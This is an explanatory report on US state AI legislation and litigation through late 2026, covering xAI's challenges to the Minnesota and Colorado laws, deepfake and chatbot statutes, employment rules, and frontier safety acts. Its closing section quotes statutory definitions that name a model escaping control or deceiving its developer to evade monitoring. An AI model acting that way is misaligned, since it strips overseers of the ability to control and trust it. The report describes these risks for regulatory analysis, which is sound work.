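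For developers, the Minnesota act differs greatly from the Texas law. Suppose users of an image generator try a million times to undress someone, and the company's filters stop 99.9% of the attempts. In Texas, filters that good would be strong evidence for the company's defense. In Minnesota, the remaining 1,000 images could bring penalties of up to $500 million, unless a court decided that a company does not "allow" what it has tried to prevent. Other deepfake laws let the company decide how to deal with misuse, but the Minnesota act in effect requires that its product generate almost no such images.

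### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota ban

Minnesota legislators passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office defended the ban in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), citing an estimate that xAI's AI system, Grok, generated about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days after a new image-editing feature became available, including 23,000 that appear to depict children.

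xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the act took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. According to TechSpot, the company said that the act could apply to harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, and that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images would owe $50 billion. The penalty figure is a maximum, so a court could impose far less. The complaint about swimwear has some basis in the text, since the act borrows its definition of an intimate part from the state's criminal code, where the term includes the breast and inner thigh.

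Judge Donovan Frank refused three times to block the act. On July 31 he denied a temporary restraining order because xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the lawsuit. He reasoned that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, and that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) confirms that he left the First Amendment question open. A few days later he also declined to suspend the act during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

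The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted xAI's request on October 2. The order put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, as MPR News (2026) reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*. *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban* (Carmenaty, 2026) reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Both reports describe the whole law as blocked, but xAI's original motion asked only to stop enforcement against xAI, so other companies may not be able to rely on the order.

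It is hard to tell from this what the appeals court thinks of the ban. Judges who block a law during an appeal normally consider the challenger's chances of winning, so they presumably saw some merit in xAI's case. xAI's delay of less than three months did not defeat its request. Eight months earlier, the same court had let Minnesota's election deepfake law stand because a challenger had waited too long, but that delay was 16 months.

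On the merits, the state has a better case than it would with an election law. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) made this comparison, noting that California's blocked election law restricted political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. In 2020, the Minnesota Supreme Court also upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent. But that law punished people who shared particular images, while HF 1606 restricts access to software. MultiState identified this restriction early on as the main weakness of HF 1606. A court could accept that the images are harmful and still object that the ban has no exception for consent.

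The ban affected Grok before any court had considered the First Amendment argument. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users out of concern about fines. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reported that the product had changed in the state by the time of the September ruling. xAI says that Grok's image tool already has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, and it has begun suing users who it claims got around them. Those suits reflect the company's view that the wrongdoer is the person who typed the request.

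### Election deepfake laws in court

Courts have been hostile to election deepfake laws when they have reached the constitutional question. Laws that restrict speech because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule no broader than necessary. Protecting elections can be a compelling interest, but states have mostly failed because their rules were too broad.

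California enacted two such laws in September 2024. AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI content about elections for 120 days before a vote, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove it. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued the day they were enacted. Governor Gavin Newsom had denounced one of his videos, which was labeled as parody and used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The court's first order, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), records his complaint that AB 2839 would let candidates, election officials and everyone who saw his videos sue him.

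Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, he found that the state had resorted to censorship without first trying fact-checking and counter-speech, and that the law let people sue even if the video could not have injured them. California argued that a creator only had to add a disclaimer, but the judge replied that a mandatory disclaimer would ruin the joke. AB 2655 failed because, The Washington Times (2025) reported, Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. California appealed, and the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026.

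Hawaii's Act 191 allowed lawsuits and criminal charges against people who recklessly distributed deceptive election ads made with AI or similar technology. A judge struck it down in January 2026 after the satirical website Babylon Bee sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The Constitution permits laws against defamation and fraud, but those laws usually require actual harm. Act 191 required only a risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote, and speakers would have had to guess how officials would judge that risk. The state's own expert accepted that better media literacy helps people recognize political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. The judge held that a state may not restrict speech to save money.

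A milder law in Montana requires a disclaimer on negative political ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). It too failed its first test in September 2026, when a federal judge found that its restrictions probably violate the First Amendment (Ibrahim, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026). The ruling lets a former legislator and a political action committee use AI-generated ads in that year's election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

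Minnesota's law on election deepfakes has survived so far, but only on procedural grounds. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without the parody label. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls could not sue over his own videos, because a video labeled as parody would not fool a reasonable person and so is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for. Musk's social media company X sued separately, and in December 2025 a judge dismissed its Section 230 claim without addressing the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that would entitle it to sue (Weld 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake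 Law*).

These decisions leave room for a narrower law, such as one that lets only the candidate sue and only over actual harm, but such a law would add little to existing defamation law. The election laws that reached court applied to speakers and, in California, platforms. None required the companies that build image and voice generators to change their models.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a program that people use for conversation and emotional support, sometimes over months, rather than to complete a task. Legislators worry most about children and about users who tell it they want to hurt themselves.

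California SB 243 (2025) is the model for many later laws. It requires operators to clearly disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is, and to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. For minors, operators must disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take measures to prevent sexual content. The act exempts customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. New York's shorter law of the same year requires a notice to users and a protocol for responding when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm.

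An operator can do much of this without changing the model. For example, a small company that builds a companion app on a model rented from a large developer can show a banner, run a timer, and add a separate program that scans messages for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a crisis line. The duties on sexual or self-harm content concern what the model itself produces, but the operator can filter that output too. The rules therefore apply directly to the large developer only when it runs its own companion service, though its customers may still ask it for a model that is easier to control.

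States enacted 14 companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, out of more than 100 bills. Brennen found that most of the new laws build on the California and New York statutes. The parties disagree mainly about how to protect children. Bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

SB 243's special protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a teenager who gives a false birth date may never get the reminders the law requires. Age verification would identify more of these teenagers, but adults would also have to prove their age, often by giving an identity document or a face scan to a company whose chatbot they have intimate conversations with.

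New Hampshire's HB 143, also from 2025, looks more like a criminal law. It makes the owner or operator of an AI chat service liable for knowingly directing communication to a child in order to encourage sexual conduct, drug use, self-harm or violent crime. That fits someone who sets up a chatbot to groom children, but it is harder to apply when a model produces a dangerous reply that nobody at the company intended, which is the more common worry about commercial chatbots. SB 243 requires a protocol, so a plaintiff can point to a missing or inadequate one without proving what anyone at the company intended.

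On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds to California's SB 243. It gives minors who use companion chatbots further protections and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that the bill was part of a package of more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, which also requires AI companies to adopt guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm.

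A child who suffers actual harm from a violation of SB 1119 can sue, and so can a parent or guardian on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. SB 243, an earlier chatbot law, had already given injured users a right to sue. The main dispute will probably be over the phrase "actual harm". A family whose child hurt themselves after months of conversations with a chatbot would have to show that the company broke a particular rule and that the breach contributed to the injury. Even an unsuccessful suit could force a company to hand over internal records about how its chatbot behaves.

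### Insurance, therapy, pricing and labels

Most other consumer laws on AI regulate the business that uses a system and place few direct duties on its developer. Maryland HB 820 (2025), for example, applies to health insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and the firms that review claims for them. When they use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, the AI may not replace a health care provider's judgment or be the only basis for denying, delaying or changing care. The tools must also not result in unlawful discrimination, and they are subject to performance reviews and audits.

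The word "only" weakens such a rule, because an insurer could have a doctor approve the software's recommendations in a few seconds each and claim to comply. The reviews and audits offer better protection, because they would reveal a high rate of wrongful denials no matter who signed the letters. They are also the part of the law most likely to affect developers, since an insurer will want a system whose results it can explain to a regulator.

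Illinois HB 1806 (2025) reserves therapy for licensed professionals, including when someone offers it online through AI. A licensed therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions. An app that advertises itself as an AI therapist cannot lawfully offer that service in Illinois. It is much less clear how the law applies to a general-purpose chatbot when a user starts to describe depression. The developer could train the model to suggest professional help, but the statute, at least in MultiState's summary, does not specify where sympathetic conversation ends and therapy begins.

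Pricing laws have even less to do with how models are designed. California AB 325 (2025) extends antitrust law to software that several competitors use to set prices. It bans distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. If rival hotels fed their private booking data into one program and charged what it recommended, the law would treat an advanced AI model and a simple formula the same way. A developer's legal risk depends on whose data the program uses and what the developer's contracts require.

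Content labeling laws can impose requirements on the generating system itself. California AB 853 will require systems on hosting platforms to include latent disclosures, which are marks in the file that software can detect but a viewer does not notice. A developer that wants its image generator on such a platform must make it mark everything it produces, whatever the user intends. The requirement works best for a service that runs on the company's own computers. If the developer releases the model for download, a user with some technical skill may be able to switch the marks off, and people who plan to deceive have the most reason to do so.

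## Laws on employment decisions and government use of AI

States have tried three ways of regulating employers' use of AI in decisions about people. Illinois extended its discrimination law to AI. California will require human review when employers rely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. In 2024, Colorado created a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but repealed it two years later, before it took effect. Laws on government use of AI rely more on disclosure, and it is harder to tell whether agencies follow them.

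The three designs give a rejected job applicant very different rights. Suppose an insurance company buys a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60 without having a person read the application. One woman scores 52 because the program deducts points for the two years she spent at home with a baby.

### Illinois: discrimination by software

Illinois HB 3773, a 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It makes employers liable if their use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, such as women. Intent is irrelevant, so an employer could break the law without knowing how its program treats gaps in applicants' careers. The law also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.

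The applicant can file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which investigates, and can later take the case to the state's Human Rights Commission or a court. She needs evidence that the deduction lowers women's scores more than men's. The company would probably answer that continuous experience matters for the job. The company or its vendor holds most of the relevant data, and HB 3773 does not require either to test the program for bias.

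An applicant may not know that software rejected her. HB 3773 requires employers to notify "an employee" that they use AI, but it leaves the details to the Department of Human Rights, so whether applicants also receive notice depends on the department's rules. The act also doesn't cover mistakes unrelated to a protected group. For example, an applicant would have no claim under it if the program misread her degree.

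Texas took nearly the opposite position on intent. Its HB 149 bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under the law a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. An automatic deduction for career gaps would rarely leave evidence of intent. Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149, so the applicant could not sue under it, though older state and federal employment law would still protect her.

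### California: human review for dismissals

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, would not help the rejected applicant. Its rules on human review and notice cover only discipline and termination, according to the statute's text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and they do not apply until July 1, 2027. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the law more broadly, as a guarantee that real people review automated employment actions.

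The act would matter to her if the company hired her and later used software to fire her. Her rights would depend on how heavily the company relied on the program:

- The company may not rely solely on the program's output.
- If it relies primarily on the output, a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as her work, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the company may not use it.
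- If the program plays a smaller part, the company has no duty to corroborate its output or to tell her about it.

If the company relies primarily on software, it must give her a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must state that a person reviewed the decision and name someone she can contact. She can also ask for a description of her data that the program used. She has no right to appeal and cannot sue under the act. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate and issue citations, and public prosecutors can bring civil cases. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

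Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. A manager who glances at a program's recommendation and agrees with it could claim to have made the decision alone. The act partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. In a case about human review, once the state shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer has the records. But an employee who never receives a notice has little reason to complain.

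Early versions of SB 947, which CalMatters reproduces, were considerably stronger than the final act. One covered any employer that used software to assist in a decision, entitled workers to a copy of 12 months of their data, and let them sue for damages. The April version, described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), still covered "deactivation", which is how app companies cut off drivers and couriers. The final act protects only employees. It also omits an earlier broad ban on software that predicts how workers will behave, and instead bars employers from predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it.

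Its predecessor, SB 7, never became law, although secondary accounts conflict on this. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB7* shows that the veto stood in March 2026. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems for employment decisions other than hiring, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. Newsom objected that advance notice was too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers. SB 947 dropped the advance notice and kept only the notice after the fact.

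### Hiring under California's privacy rules

Other California rules do cover hiring. The state's civil rights regulations apply its discrimination law to automated systems, which gives job applicants a claim similar to the one in Illinois. New privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's new act.

The privacy regulations apply to companies above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. They cover only significant decisions that software makes without human involvement, which would include the insurance company's automatic cutoff. The company would have to tell the applicant about the program before or when it collects her information, and explain afterward how the program processed her data if she asks. In general, a business must also let people opt out of the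 automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

That last right has an exception that could easily defeat her claim. A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the program solely to assess ability to do the job, and the program works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The company would say its scoring program meets both conditions. She would then have to argue about discrimination again, though with more information than an applicant in Illinois is likely to have.

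The company could also avoid the privacy rules by adding a human reviewer. The reviewer would have to understand the score, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the outcome. Someone who simply approves the scores without considering them, as an insurer's doctor might, would not meet this test, but a regulator would have to look closely to find out.

### What Colorado enacted in 2024

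Colorado's SB 24-205 went further than either state by requiring companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. It covered AI systems that made or were a substantial factor in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and government services. Developers and deployers of these "high-risk" systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including both deliberate bias and unlawful disparate impact.

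The insurance company, as the deployer, would have needed a risk management program and a yearly impact assessment of the scoring software. A serious assessment would have compared the scores of men and women and probably found the effect of the deduction for career gaps. If the company had discovered that the software discriminated, it would have had to inform the attorney general within 90 days. The vendor, as the developer, would have had to give the company the documentation needed for the assessment.

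Colorado's act would have required the company to tell the applicant before the decision that it used such a system. After rejecting her, the company would have had to give her the main reasons and let her correct wrong data. Correction would not have helped her because the two-year gap was real, but she could have appealed to a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, as with the Texas act.

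### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

The officials responsible for the act gave it unusually weak support. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser both worried about how differing state rules would affect the technology industry, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Legislators tried to amend the act, but for a long time they could agree only to postpone it, which they did in a special session in August 2025.

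xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act was to take effect. The company brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the act would force it to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague.

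The Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side on April 24, and the judge agreed the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI regulation. The department had a right to intervene because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important.

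The Justice Department (2026) made a narrower argument than xAI. In its complaint, the department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It reasoned that some disparities in a system's output are inevitable, so a company that feared liability would adjust the system until its results were equal across groups. In the department's view, the state was pressing companies to treat people differently by race and sex, which the Constitution rarely permits.

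The exemption for diversity was the weakest part of the act, because it expressly favored some uses of race and sex over others. The objection to disparate impact liability is much more ambitious, because federal employment law has recognized such liability since the 1970s and Illinois HB 3773 depends on the same idea. A company can also often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's sex. The insurance company, for example, could stop deducting points for career gaps for both men and women. No court has ruled on the department's theory in this case.

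Weiser did not press for immediate enforcement. He and the other two parties asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might soon change the law, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27.

Sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9, according to the legislative record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit and the June deadline probably sped up its passage, but Colorado's leaders had wanted to rewrite the act since 2024.

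### What the replacement removed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). CFO Dive (2026) noted that it also removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination. The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences an important decision, and its duties mainly concern what people are told and can request after a bad outcome.

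| | 2024 act (never applied) | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No duty in the act; existing discrimination law applies |
| Developer's duties to deployers | Documentation on uses, data, limits and the risk of discrimination | Documentation on uses, categories of training data, limits and human review |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk-management program and yearly impact assessments | Records kept for at least three years |
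| Before a decision | Notice with a description of the system | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After a rejection | Main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal | Description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must first allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed |

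Under the replacement, the insurance company must tell the applicant within 30 days what part the program played in her rejection and how to get more information, including the program's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. She can have factual errors corrected, but not the score itself, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores.

Her best remedy is human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the program's output. This should mean that a person reads her application, and it is a much better definition of review than one that only requires a person to be involved. However, the company only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 20,000 rejected applicants will argue that reviewing them all does not meet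 that standard.

The replacement act also makes patterns of discrimination less likely to be discovered. Human review may get an interview for one woman who lost points for taking time off to raise a child, while the program continues to deduct points from other applicants who did the same. The 2024 act would have required the company to examine the results for all applicants and report any discrimination it found. Now an applicant who suspects bias has to bring a case under existing discrimination law. The new act creates no new right to sue, but it sets rules for dividing fault between the developer and the deployer in such cases.

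Colorado's attorney general also loses the discrimination reports and access to impact assessments that the 2024 act would have required companies to provide. No state regulator had received such information about AI across so many industries. Reviewing the assessments would have given staff practice in judging the risk assessments that frontier safety laws require.

The replacement does more than the 2024 act to exempt general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot that answers questions or generates content falls outside the definition if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. A developer such as xAI can therefore avoid most of the replacement's requirements by forbidding such uses in its terms and not selling its chatbot as a hiring tool. An employer that violates those terms by screening applicants with the chatbot could still have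 duties of its own under the act.

### What is in force in Colorado

In early December 2026, neither version's duties apply to anyone. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) confirms that the replacement's duties begin on January 1, 2027. Trackers that still show a start on February 1 or June 30, 2026 are out of date. The legislature's page can also mislead, because it gives the replacement's effective date as May 14, 2026, the day Polis signed it.

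Even then, the state will not be able to enforce them immediately. Chung's April 27 order, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), also covers any replacement law enacted in the same session. It bars Weiser from starting an enforcement action or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The ban is not limited to violations by xAI. The company has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file its request, and the docket showed no such filing by mid-November.

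If Weiser adopts the rules at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file, and the court will then need time to decide. Companies could break the new law for months without risking a state penalty for what they did in that period. The 60-day grace period for fixable violations would be in addition to this.

It is unclear how much of the lawsuit can survive. The provisions that the Justice Department attacked no longer exist, and xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint. The company could still argue that the new notices compel speech or that Colorado is regulating commerce in other states. Those arguments would be harder to win against a law that mainly requires factual statements about a decision. Colorado could also cite the exemption for chatbots to argue that the act barely affects xAI.

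The final rules will determine how many employers the act covers. Regulators published a draft in August and asked for comments on two possible tests for when a tool counts as influencing a decision. Fisher Phillips (2026), in a separate note on the draft, warned that the choice determines whether some of the most common recruiting tools fall under the act. A program that only ranks applications from strongest to weakest is a borderline case, because a recruiter may never reach the bottom of the list.

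In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office has said that it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection has some force, since Weiser's term ends in January 2027.

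### Inventories of government systems

California's SB 947 covers public employers, including state agencies, cities and school districts, as well as companies. Agencies also use AI to detect fraud, assess prisoners and decide who receives benefits. The people affected usually cannot switch to another provider, and they may not know that software was involved. The most basic response is an inventory of the AI systems that agencies use.

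California requires its Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to. CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the department had surveyed nearly 200 state bodies and none had reported a high-risk system. Yet the state's prisons used algorithms to predict whether people would reoffend, and its unemployment agency had used software to flag claims as possible fraud.

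The agencies may have answered in good faith. California's definition covers systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with serious effects, and an agency can believe that its staff still make the real decision. But an inventory based on such answers falsely reassures legislators. The state would get a better inventory by asking agencies to list all software that scores or ranks people and having someone else judge which systems are high-risk.

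New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, began as a broader measure. As signed, it required continuing and meaningful human review when agencies used automated systems for benefits or for other decisions that materially affect people's rights or safety. Agencies also had to assess each system for accuracy and bias at least every two years, and stop using it if the assessment found discriminatory results. They had to send the assessments to the governor and legislative leaders and make them public.

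Legislators amended the act within months, so the 2024 text no longer reliably describes what agencies must do. The amended version protects public employees, but it focuses on disclosure of the automated tools that agencies use in employment decisions and on a central AI inventory at the state's Office of Information Technology Services. The change also affects oversight, because the public can learn from an inventory that a system exists but not how often it is wrong, which an assessment would show.

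### Disclosure to the public and the courts

The public-sector rules in Texas HB 149 produce less information than either inventory, and no central office collects any of it. Agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, even if it is obvious. Someone who asks an agency's chatbot about a license learns that it is AI but not how often it is wrong.

HB 149 also bans some government uses of AI. Public bodies may not use it for social scoring, which means rating people's behavior or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. They also may not use it to identify people by matching biometric data with images from the internet without consent, if doing so would violate those people's rights. The attorney general enforces the act, but the same office normally defends state agencies in court, so an agency that quietly breaks the rules is unlikely to face an aggressive investigation.

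California's SB 524, a 2025 law on police reports, produces the most useful evidence of the three. Some police departments use software that drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. Since January 2026, a report written partly or wholly with AI must include a disclosure that names the program, and the officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program used.

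The draft makes the law valuable because nothing else shows which words in the final report came from the software. If the software writes that a suspect "reached for his waistband" and the officer leaves the sentence in, a defense lawyer can compare the draft and the final report with the video, then ask the officer in court whether they remember the movement or only approved the wording.

Prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges get information under SB 524 one case at a time, and only when someone asks for the draft. Police departments do not have to send their drafts to any state office, so no one is responsible for tracking how often the software makes mistakes or whether some departments ignore the law. Compliance is also hard to measure in Texas, where a missing chatbot notice leaves no record unless a member of the public complains. New York's central inventory is easier to check because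 journalists and auditors can compare it with agencies' contracts and budgets.

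## Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states require the largest AI developers to plan for catastrophic risk, but none of them lets officials block the release of a model because it is dangerous. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. Under all three, a developer must write, publish and follow its own safety plan and report serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to check whether the developer followed its plan.

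### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before SB 53, California considered a much stronger bill, SB 1047. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces SB 53 back to that bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

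Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The announcement summed up the group's approach as "trust, but verify".

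California's bill lost most of its verification requirements before it passed. An earlier draft would have required large developers, starting in 2030, to have outside auditors check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the 2030 start gave the young auditing industry time to grow. The final act has no audit requirement. It is stricter than that draft in one respect, because it counts an incident as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of more than 100. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

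### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the act's whole text with language close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts.

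Illinois acted faster and with less opposition. Senators revived SB 315 in May 2026 after it had sat idle for a year. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Two of the companies it regulates, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported it (Malackowski and Malackowski, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026).

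The companies' support is less surprising given what the acts require. The California and New York acts both note that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law. A developer that already publishes a framework loses little when the state requires it to, and its less careful competitors have to publish one too.

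Only California, New York and Illinois appear to have enacted frontier safety laws as of early December 2026. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, covers only these three states. Connecticut has adopted only whistleblower protection.

### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach that number. The total includes later training that the developer adds to an existing model, such as fine-tuning.

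A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties, including the safety framework and the risk summaries, apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

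The main penalties in all three acts apply only to large developers. A startup with billions of dollars in funding but little revenue could train a frontier model, hide a fatal incident and owe no penalty under those provisions, though the state might be able to use another law. New York's original act defined large developers by computing power, which could have included such a startup. The 2026 amendment switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

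The computing threshold could also become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

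### Which dangers count

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. All three laws set the same thresholds for the harm that a model could contribute to in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The laws also share the same three qualifying causes: an AI model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a harmful act without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The harmful acts are cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

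A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information in the model's output that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Lawful federal government activity is also exempt, so the laws don't cover a military accident involving a frontier model if the military acted lawfully. A fall in a company's share price, however large, does not count as property damage.

The reporting duties depend on a second definition, that of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

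- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

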